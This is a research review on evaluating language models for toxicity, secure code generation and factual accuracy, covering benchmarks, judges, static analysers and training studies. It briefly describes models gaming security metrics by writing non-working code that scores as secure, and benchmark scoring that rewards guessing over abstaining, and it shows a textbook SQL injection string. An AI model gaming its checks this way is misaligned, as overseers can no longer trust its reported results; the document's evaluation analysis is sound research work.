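A base model's toxicity may be a poor guide to its toxicity after later treatment. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an online forum with a great deal of abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent, held the C4 text constant at about 20 billion tokens, and trained each version with two seeds.

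They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including supervised finetuning, DPO and steering, which shifts the activity of 30 of the model's attention heads away from toxicity during generation. In the table below, toxicity is the Perspective score out of 100 on 3,000 prompts from each dataset, and loss is measured on general web text. Each cell gives the result for the clean model, then for the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan text.

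| Later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
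| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues suggest that training on more toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which treatments can suppress with less damage. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity support this, though the difference is small. Their accuracy was on average about 0.9 points higher for the model with 25 per cent 4chan text than for the clean one.

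The steering results look less impressive when the models are compared at equal general loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model with medium steering scores 14.3 at a loss of 2.85. Interpolating between the clean model's medium and strong steering settings gives about 14.7 at the same loss, so the 4chan model's advantage almost disappears. On ToxiGen its advantage remains large, at 8.2 against about 21 for the clean model. However, Li and colleagues used ToxiGen to train the internal classifiers. If the steering directions came from the same text, that test would favour steering.

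Strong steering raised the 4chan model's perplexity from 13.7 to 25.3. The results don't include a coherence score for the steered text, so some of the drop in toxicity to 2.6 could come from damaged writing. The DPO result is more convincing because DPO cut toxicity on both datasets with almost no difference in loss.

All these toxicity scores come from Perspective, without human ratings to check them. Li and colleagues also picked the 10 per cent mixture because it gave the lowest toxicity after steering on ToxiGen, so the comparison slightly favours that mixture. In a separate test with optimised attack strings, attacks under strong steering succeeded 46 per cent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against the 4chan model. The test used 200 prompts, so that gap could be due to chance.

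The experiment also does not show whether toxicity itself helps. Adding 4chan text gave the model more informal conversation, which is less common in C4, and about 2 billion extra training tokens. Either could explain the benefit. A control model trained with the same amount of polite forum text would separate the effect of toxicity from these two. Even so, the reversal after DPO is a good reason to compare filtered and unfiltered models after identical post-training, not only as base models.

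## Measuring code safety and quality

Papers on generated code often conflate style, functional correctness and security. Style covers layout and naming, which are all the checker in the 2023 experiment measured. Functional correctness means the program does what its user asked for, and security means an attacker can't make it do something else.

### One program, three verdicts

This Python function checks whether a name is in a database:

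```python
def user_exists(conn, name):
    query = f"SELECT 1 FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return conn.execute(query).fetchone() is not None
```

The function follows the style guide and passes the obvious unit tests (short automatic checks of a program's behaviour), returning True for a name in the table and False for one that isn't. But it pastes the name straight into the database command, a flaw called SQL injection. If someone enters `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes "the name is empty or 1 equals 1", which is true of every row, so the function returns True. By replacing "1 equals 1" with other conditions, an attacker can learn the contents of the database one yes-or-no question at a time.

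The safe version sends the name separately:

```python
def user_exists(conn, name):
    query = "SELECT 1 FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return conn.execute(query, (name,)).fetchone() is not None
```

The question mark reserves a place for the name, and the database treats whatever goes there as plain text.

Whether a security flaw also shows up as a functional failure depends partly on the tests. A unit test with the name O'Brien would have exposed the unsafe version, because the apostrophe breaks the query.

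### pass@k and the joint score

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators draw several samples per problem. The usual measure, pass@k, comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex. It estimates the chance that at least one of k samples passes all the unit tests. If c of n samples pass, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

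C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k that contain only failures. If 3 of 20 samples are correct, 19,448 of the 184,756 possible groups of ten contain only failures, so pass@10 is 0.895.

The joint score uses the same formula but counts only samples that are both correct and secure. If just one of the three correct samples is also secure, the joint score at k = 10 is 0.5. At k = 1, the correctness score is 0.15 and the joint score is 0.05.

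A high k overstates a model's security more than its functional correctness. A user with ten samples can run the unit tests to find one that works, but usually has no test for which working samples are secure. In the example, someone who picks a working sample at random has a one in three chance of getting the secure one. The joint score at k = 1 is therefore closer to what users experience.

### Security scores that reward doing nothing

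A security rate computed over all output can count useless programs as successes. For example, if a model replaces the body of `user_exists` with `return False`, the function never touches the database, so no attack on it can succeed. A model can raise its rate by writing more programs like this. The judge prompt in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) has this weakness because it calls for an insecurity rating from 0 to 100 and states that incorrect code is fine.

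The problem has affected published methods. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested four techniques for making models write safer code, including SVEN, a 2023 method that finetunes a model on code with and without vulnerabilities. When they applied SVEN to the model DeepSeek-Coder, 69 working but insecure programs stopped working and were counted as secure. In about three-quarters of these, the new version left out the vulnerable code.

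Measuring function and security on separate sets of problems doesn't show how many programs both work and are secure. If 60 per cent of a model's programs work on one set and 60 per cent are secure on another, the share that are both could be from 20 to 60 per cent, even if the two sets are equally hard.

SafeCoder, from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), shows how much separate tests can hide. In its original evaluation, SafeCoder made the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama much more secure with no loss of function. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEval*, retested the released model on problems that check both properties of the same program:

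| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 30.8% | 13.8% | 45% |
| With SafeCoder | 15.4% | 7.4% | 48% |

When scored on single samples, SafeCoder halved the number of working programs and barely changed how many of them were secure. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether. Ordinary coding tests don't detect this alignment tax because they consist mostly of algorithmic puzzles that don't involve files, databases or passwords.

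The last column can also mislead if a paper reports it alone. A model that solves only the easiest problems may have a high secure share because those problems offer few chances to write insecure code. The joint score avoids this problem, and reporting the functional score beside it shows whether a change in the joint score came from functionality or security.

### Static analysers, attacks and judges

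Static analysers read a program without running it. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Semgrep matches code against syntax patterns, while CodeQL stores the program in a database and can trace data across functions. In the unsafe example, this tracing would follow `name` from the user's input to the database call. The tracing relies on fixed lists of where untrusted data enters a program and where it can do harm, so it can't account for a particular application's purpose.

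Small changes in how code is written can defeat these rules. Peng and colleagues examined a CodeQL rule meant to detect insecure checks of web addresses by matching particular Python operations. It missed two insecure checks written slightly differently and flagged a secure one.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) measured the error rates on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Trained reviewers checked each program for the one weakness its task was designed to provoke, and found it in 39 per cent. Dai and colleagues did a smaller manual check on programs from a model finetuned with SVEN, and included two language models as judges. They state a sample size of 44, but their results add up to 42.

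| Study | Scorer | Vulnerable programs caught | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 34% | about 11% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 54% | about 32% |
| Dai and colleagues | CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Dai and colleagues | Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Dai and colleagues | Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Dai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
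| Dai and colleagues | Llama 3.3-70B as judge | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The percentages of safe programs flagged are calculated from the precision and recall that Firouzi and Ghafari report. Llama flagged every program, so its verdicts don't help distinguish safe programs from unsafe ones. Both judges are models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

An analyser can also get the overall rate right while misjudging individual programs. Semgrep classified 60 per cent of the 1,080 programs as secure and the reviewers 61 per cent, because Semgrep had about as many misses as false alarms. False alarms would hide progress in a safer model, as they can with toxicity classifiers. If the true share of vulnerable programs fell from 39 to 10 per cent and Semgrep's error rates stayed the same, the share it flags would fall only from 40 to 34 per cent.

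Using several analysers helps because each covers different weaknesses. In *PurpCode* (2025), CodeQL detected 4 of the 25 weakness types that one standard list ranks as most dangerous, and Amazon's CodeGuru detected 11. However, counting a program as insecure when any analyser flags it also combines their false alarms.

Dynamic tests run the program and attack it. For `user_exists`, a test would enter `' OR '1'='1` and check that the function returns `False`. CWEval's tests also time programs to find inputs that make them hang, and use a memory checker to catch illegal reads. Each task includes a safe and an unsafe reference program, both functionally correct, to confirm that the safe one passes the security test and the unsafe one fails.

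A program's failure on an attack test is better evidence of a vulnerability than an analyser's warning, as long as the test observes the program's behaviour. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that many existing tests for known vulnerabilities only inspected the source text. A program could sometimes pass by including the right comments, so security experts rewrote the tests. Even good tests that run the program miss attacks that the test writers didn't think of, so a program that passes may still be insecure.

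### Secure-code benchmarks from 2021 to 2026

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) found that about 40 per cent of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for security-relevant tasks were vulnerable. The Codex paper of the same year described insecure code as a "bad habit" that a model can pick up from its training data. The paper reported no clear trend in insecure code across models that differed more than tenfold in size, and took this as a sign of an alignment problem. SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024) evaluated security mainly with CodeQL.

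Benchmarks from 2025 onwards test each program for both function and security. CWEval has 119 short tasks in five languages, covering 31 types of weakness. BaxBench has 392 tasks that each require a complete web backend, the part of a website that runs on the server. Its evaluators attack the backends that work, and *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks succeed against around half of them.

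Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on 32 models. In all seven model families, the newest main model wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the oldest did. The newest models still had a gap between working and secure code, ranging from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

LSCBench, from Wu and colleagues, is a much harder benchmark. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions never mention security. Six recent coding agents produced working code on 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure on only 25.1 per cent.

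| Benchmark | System | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | about 66% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| LSCBench, with a security reminder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| 48 other tasks | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 48 other tasks, with a security instruction | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 88.8% | 87.9% |

The last two rows come from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026). The systems differ, so the table can't rank them, but the choice of benchmark has a large effect. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 13-point gap on CWEval and a 64-point gap on LSCBench. One reason is that Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects, while CWEval's tasks need about ten lines of code each.

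Some of LSCBench's tasks also depend on rules that the instructions leave out, such as which data a program may reveal, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model lacks coding knowledge. Agents wrote secure working code in 34 per cent of attempts on memory-safety tasks, where the defence is usually a local check, but in less than 1 per cent of attempts on information-exposure tasks. Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the benchmark and used its own model, Qwen3.8-Max, to help write the tests and instructions. That model ranked in the middle of the models tested.

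CWEval is more practical than LSCBench for comparing pretraining objectives. Its tasks involve completing a function from a signature and a comment, which a base model can do, and CodeLlama-7B, a fairly small model, solves some of them. Small base models would probably all score close to zero on LSCBench.

The mix of languages and weaknesses should also stay the same for every model. Across the 32 models, 73 per cent of working Go programs that checked a signed login token did so insecurely, compared with 4 per cent of the Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to specify the signing algorithm, which prevents the usual mistake. Totals can also hide new flaws, since *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* reports that attempts to remove some weaknesses sometimes introduced others.

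### What training studies have found

Few controlled experiments change pretraining data or objectives to improve code security. Korbak and colleagues changed the objective to improve code style, not security. The closest evidence comes from finetuning models after standard pretraining.

The largest such experiment is by Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They finetuned a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on 4.4 million Python functions. They then finetuned a fresh copy of the original model on the same data, leaving out the about 6 per cent of functions in which Semgrep had found a quality issue or a syntax error. Both models wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions, and Semgrep checked the results.

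| Measure | Full data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with at least one issue | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| All issues | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security issues | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| pass@1 on HumanEval | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Total issues fell by 69 per cent but security issues by only 45 per cent, according to the paper's breakdown. Most of the other issues concerned maintainability or good practice, such as useless conditions, so the drop from 5.85 to 2.16 per cent mostly reflects better code quality. The starting model had about 5,150 security issues. Finetuning on the full data barely reduced that number, while finetuning on the cleaned data nearly halved it.

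The researchers used Semgrep both to clean the data and to grade the output, so the experiment can't show what happened to flaws that Semgrep misses. When they checked 400 of its warnings by hand, 97.75 per cent were correct, a much higher share than in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. The warnings in this sample covered all kinds of quality issues, many of which were easy to recognise from a single line. The check also didn't measure how many flaws Semgrep missed.

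Even a correct Semgrep match may not be a real vulnerability. In one of the paper's examples, the first model hashed a vehicle's listing number with MD5, an outdated algorithm, and the second used SHA-256. Semgrep counts this as a security improvement, but MD5 may be harmless if the hash is only a column label.

The stable HumanEval score is encouraging, but SafeCoder also maintained its performance on ordinary coding tests. Running both models on CWEval would test whether training on the cleaned data preserved the ability to write security-sensitive code.

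Xia's experiment, described in the first section, provides much weaker support. Xia finetuned CodeT5, another pretrained model, on data without the 6 per cent of functions that Bandit had flagged. The test had only five prompts, and both models mostly wrote broken code. On the database prompt, the model finetuned on filtered data used question marks as placeholders instead of pasting in names, but it kept repeating the same condition.

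The best evidence on changing the objective comes from SafeCoder's negative training, which penalises insecure programs, as unlikelihood training does. Leaving it out lowered the security score by 5.1 per cent for StarCoder-1B and 10.6 per cent for Phi-2. But code can score as secure without working, so some of the benefit may come from the models avoiding risky tasks.

These studies can stand in for pretraining experiments as evidence that the code a model trains on affects the flaws in the code it writes, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Finetuning comes last and often resembles the test, which could make its effect larger than that of pretraining. However, the starting model has already learned insecure patterns from a huge corpus, which could make the effect smaller. Finetuning also cannot show whether the benefits of a cleaner pretraining corpus would last through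 later training, or how much the filtering would reduce general ability.

### Why code is hard to score for training

Dynamic tests are the most trustworthy way to score code, but they are rarely usable on a pretraining corpus. Someone has to write an attack for each program, and many files from the web won't run without the rest of their project. Filtering, tagging and penalising therefore depend on static analysers and judges, which make the errors described above.

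A scorer that reads one line at a time, as in the 2023 experiment, will probably miss many vulnerabilities. In the unsafe `user_exists`, the second line only builds text, which is harmless until something runs it. The third line runs a query, which is safe if the query contains no outside input. The flaw comes from combining the two lines. In a real project, they may be in different files, or another function may have already checked the name. In LSCBench, half of the official fixes change 18 lines or fewer, while the typical project has about 70,000 lines.

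Safe and unsafe versions of a function share almost all their tokens, so a label on the whole function gives little information about which tokens matter. Average loss barely reflects the difference either. If one token in a 200-token function decides whether it is safe, and a model raises its probability of the safe choice from 0.5 to 0.9, its average loss on the function falls by only 0.003. Pairs of safe and unsafe versions can help because comparing them shows which tokens changed.

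Removing all insecure code from the corpus may not be desirable. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) recommends that training include a substantial share of tasks with vulnerable existing code, so that models learn not to copy its flaws. Agents on LSCBench were at least as likely to write secure working code when rebuilding part of a project as when filling in a single function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function makes the agent more likely to reproduce the original flaw. A model trained only on secure files would have no practice resisting this, so a fair test of filtering should include prompts that begin with insecure code.

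## Measuring factual accuracy

Scoring a model's factual accuracy requires a reference, such as an encyclopedia or a list of correct answers. Unlike an insecure program, which a tester can expose by attacking it, a false sentence causes no visible failure.

Even with a reference answer, language-model judges are less reliable on facts than on safety. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model judge with expert annotators who applied the same criteria. The two agreed on 98.4 per cent of safety labels but only 77.6 per cent of factuality labels. The factuality criterion also covered completeness, which leaves more room for disagreement.

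The reference also limits which claims a scorer can identify as true. A test based on Wikipedia counts a true claim as unsupported if the relevant article leaves it out. In Self-Improving Pretraining, the reference was the original text of each document, so correcting a false document could lower the reward.

### Why true training text isn't enough

Kalai and colleagues list several causes of false statements, including errors copied from the corpus, facts too rare to learn, and tasks that a model represents badly. In an example of the last, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because models process tokens rather than letters. Removing false documents from the corpus addresses only the copied errors.

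A model can also combine true sentences into a false one. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping et al., 2022) describes a 530-billion-parameter model that named Gayle Forman, instead of Nicholas Sparks, as the author of the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*. The two write similar kinds of novels, so their names appear in similar contexts, and a model trained only on accurate articles about each could make the same mistake.

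The proof by Kalai and colleagues treats the model as a classifier that sorts true statements from false ones. It accepts a statement if the model's probability for it exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible false answers. The classifier's test consists half of true statements from the corpus and half of random false ones. The model's error rate when it generates text then has a lower bound:

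error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / false answers) − δ

A question about a person's birthday has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier misjudges 20 per cent of statements about birthdays, the model's rate of wrong dates must be at least 39 per cent minus δ.

The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the corpus. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. To make fewer errors on facts it can't learn, a model has to be miscalibrated in this sense, for instance by answering "I don't know" far more often than people do in the corpus.

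An objective that improves factuality may therefore have to raise next-token loss on some factual text. As with abusive text, that increase should not count as an alignment tax.

### What the main tests measure

| Test | Task | What it measures | Use with a base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer 817 questions that invite common misconceptions | Repeating popular falsehoods | Yes, as multiple choice |
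| FActScore | Write biographies, which a scorer splits into single claims | Share of claims that Wikipedia supports | Yes, with an opening such as "Marie Curie was" |
| HaluEval | Decide whether a given text contains invented facts | Recognising false claims, not avoiding them | Poor fit |
| FactualityPrompts | Continue a true or false sentence | Agreement with Wikipedia | Yes |
| SimpleQA | Answer short questions about obscure facts | Recall and willingness to abstain | Recall only, after worked examples |
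| FACTS | Answer questions from memory, images, documents and web search | Average accuracy on four kinds of task | Poor fit, except perhaps the memory questions |

TruthfulQA and SimpleQA can give opposite results for the same treatment. Removing conspiracy theories from a corpus might improve a model's TruthfulQA score without teaching it the obscure facts, such as birthdays, that SimpleQA tests. The effect of model size can also depend on the benchmark. Early TruthfulQA results suggested that larger models were less truthful, while Lee and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors about names on FactualityPrompts. This may be because larger models are better at learning both facts and popular misconceptions.

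In TruthfulQA's free-answer version, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so researchers also need to report how informative the answers are. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) consider TruthfulQA too easy to distinguish the best current models, but it can still distinguish small base models, which often score far below the maximum.

FactualityPrompts uses two automatic measures. The named-entity error rate is the share of names, dates and similar items in a continuation that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. It would miss the error in "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" because the article on Obama mentions Chicago. The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that a classifier labels as following from a Wikipedia sentence. It catches more false relationships but also counts true claims as unsupported when the retrieved sentences don't cover them.

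Lee and colleagues checked both measures against human ratings of 200 continuations. The correlations were 0.81 for entailment and −0.77 for name errors when one of the researchers did the rating, but fell to 0.47 and −0.46 for a majority vote that added two crowdworkers. Fact-checking is hard for people too, but the weaker correlations leave considerable doubt about small differences between models.

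*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) introduced FACTOR, which is better suited to comparing pretraining objectives. It tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true completion than to a slightly altered false one. In one example, a man becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in the true version and declines the position in the false one. The test requires no judge and no instruction-following. GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B had similar perplexity but clearly different accuracy on FACTOR, so general loss can't replace it as a measure of factuality. FACTOR doesn't measure how often a model would bring up a false claim unprompted.

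### Standings on SimpleQA and FACTS

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. This may disadvantage models that share GPT-4's gaps in knowledge. Haas and colleagues later found wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates in the set, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut it to 1,000 questions for SimpleQA Verified.

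In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. It scored 55.6, close to its 55.1 on the original. The cleaning had raised its score to 58.4 before a final step removed the easiest questions. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so small differences between training methods could easily be due to chance.

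Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report accuracy on four separate tasks. These are selected results from December 2025, before the release of models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5:

| Model | Average | Memory | Search | Documents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
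| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |

The average hides large differences between the component scores. Claude Opus 4.5 answered less than a third of the memory questions correctly but nearly three-quarters of the search questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average but was worse than its predecessor at staying faithful to a supplied document. The memory score is the most relevant for a pretraining experiment, since the others also depend on tools, images or instruction-following.

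Google built FACTS, but its choices probably don't explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead on the benchmark. Although Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers to the memory questions and graded the responses, human annotators checked the answers, and a panel of judges from three companies gave the same ranking. Gemini 3 Pro also led on OpenAI's original SimpleQA when an OpenAI model did the grading. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up by Kalai and colleagues in *Nature*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 71 per cent correctly in those runs, from February 2026, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-5 and Grok 4 and 37 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

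### Sixteen true claims or five

Suppose two models each write a biography of the same person. Model A's biography contains 20 claims, of which 16 are true. Model B's contains five, all true.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of claims that are true) | 80% | 100% | B |
| Number of true claims | 16 | 5 | A |
| True claims minus false claims | 12 | 5 | A |
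| True claims minus 3 × false claims | 4 | 5 | B |

Model B is better only if a false claim does more than 2.75 times as much harm as a true claim does good. That might be the case for a medical summary but not for a list of ideas to check.

Another approach is to decide how many true claims a good answer needs. If it needs five, both models provide enough and B is more precise. If it needs 20, A provides 80 per cent of them and B provides 25 per cent. F1@K, a measure for long answers, is the harmonic mean of precision and this coverage, where K is the number of true claims needed. With K = 5, A scores 0.89 and B scores 1. With K = 20, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.40.

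The way a metric treats refusals can change which model ranks higher. Suppose models A and B are each asked for ten biographies. A writes all ten with an average precision of 80 per cent, while B declines the five about less famous people and makes only true claims in the rest. FActScore averages precision over the biographies a model writes, so B scores 100 per cent and A scores 80. If each refusal counts as zero, B falls to 50 per cent and A remains at 80. A paper should therefore report precision, true claims per request and the refusal rate together.

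### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps false answers persist through post-training, because developers choose data and methods that raise benchmark scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

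On the memory questions in FACTS, OpenAI's o3 scored higher than GPT-5 on accuracy, 57.0 to 55.7 per cent. But o3 gave wrong answers to about 41 per cent of questions, compared with 31 per cent for GPT-5, which abstained more often.

SimpleQA's F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, reduces this incentive without removing it:

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

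Under this formula, one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is greater than half the current F1. That threshold is about 28 per cent for a model scoring 55.6 per cent, but only 5 per cent for a small model scoring 10 per cent. The measure therefore does little to discourage guessing in the small models that most pretraining experiments use.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). A one-point penalty sets that threshold at 50 per cent, and a nine-point penalty at 90 per cent.

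The *Nature* follow-up tested this on SimpleQA with four models and a simple method for reducing errors, in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the method cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent. With a stated penalty of one point per wrong answer, it raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models improved too. Without the method, all four had negative scores at penalties of three and nine points, so abstaining every time would have scored higher.

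The method also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but in that condition the models picked the better of their two answers and did not abstain, so the result is not evidence about whether abstention can improve plain accuracy.

Incentives can change whether a language model asserts something false. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2 per cent of SimpleQA questions under the standard instructions and on 1.5 per cent when told to make its best guess. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that incentives change only a model's style, because it must always produce a next token and has no mechanism for withholding output. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, so a model can produce it instead of a false answer.

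*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) offers a more limited reply, pointing out that Kalai and colleagues don't experimentally separate lack of knowledge from the incentive to guess. Its own design compares questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable questions. The model is about equally poor at retrieving answers to both, but the honest response is different.

There is strong evidence that instructions affect whether models abstain. It is plausible that leaderboards led developers to train models that guess, but this is harder to test. The most direct test would be to train copies of the same model under different scoring rules.

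### Training for factual accuracy

In an early controlled test of changes to the data and the objective, Lee and colleagues further trained a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia in several ways. One version put the article's title before each sentence as a "topic prefix", so that a sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator" appears with the name of the person it describes.

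Another version added a sentence-completion loss, which masks the training loss on the first half of each sentence. Lee and colleagues reasoned that a sentence usually becomes false near its end, once the opening has limited what could truthfully follow.

The results below are for true prompts, with the same sampling settings throughout. Variety is the share of distinct four-word sequences.

| Further training | Name errors | Entailment ratio | Variety |
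|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 |
| Plain Wikipedia | 52.5% | 2.8% | 0.85 |
| Wikipedia with topic prefixes | 34.4% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| Topic prefixes and sentence-completion loss | 31.6% | 7.6% | 0.81 |

More training on mostly accurate text had almost no effect by itself. Since the plain and prefixed versions used the same source, the improvement probably came from how the facts were presented, not from better facts. The results don't include sentence-completion loss without prefixes, so it's unclear whether that loss would work alone.

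The paper's main result, a drop in name errors from 33.3 to 14.5 per cent for the 530-billion-parameter model, comes from both training and a new decoder that narrows the choice of tokens as each sentence goes on. With the original decoder, training reduced errors to 18.3 per cent and variety from 0.90 to 0.68. Without this training, the model's error rate was 20.9 per cent with greedy decoding, and its entailment ratio was 31.9 per cent, higher than the full method's 25.5. Decoding alone can therefore change a factuality score substantially, although the greedy text was far more repetitive.

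Self-Improving Pretraining is the only one of the newer pretraining experiments described so far that rewarded factuality directly. Its judge gave full marks to any continuation without false statements, even if it asserted very little, so the method's factuality gains could partly come from vaguer text.

Two post-training studies measured how often a model declined to answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded Qwen3-8B equally for a correct answer and for admitting uncertainty, and gave no reward for a wrong answer. After this training, the model declined to answer 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent.

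After training, the model gave about 18 correct and 27 wrong answers per 100 questions. The original model would have given 22 correct and 78 wrong if it had answered everything. Most of the improvement therefore came from withholding wrong answers, though the trained model also gave slightly fewer correct ones.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. Because post-training can teach a model to abstain, a pretraining method that only makes a model more cautious should have to outperform that training.

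### Knowledge, calibration and saying less

A factuality score can rise because a model knows more, because it is better at judging which of its answers are likely to be right, or because it simply says less. Two OpenAI models tested in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* show how to separate these explanations:

| SimpleQA instructions | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
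|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Standard | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Always guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Always guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Under the standard instructions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models must answer every question, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy under the standard instructions came from declining to answer more often, not from weaker factual recall.

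The model also tended to abstain on questions it would have answered incorrectly. Under the standard instructions, 43 per cent of its answers were correct. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about six more right, or 9 per cent of the added answers. If it had abstained at random, the two percentages would have been about the same.

To test whether a model has learned more facts, researchers can require it to answer every question and compare accuracy. For base models, they can use FACTOR or put several worked examples before each question. If accuracy doesn't improve, the model probably hasn't learned more of the facts in the test.

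To compare calibration, an evaluator should have the models answer the same number of questions. One way is to rank each model's answers by the probability the model assigns them, keep the top 40 per cent and compare accuracy. A model with no more factual knowledge than another will score higher if it ranks its answers better. This test works for base models, which have not been trained to judge when to abstain.

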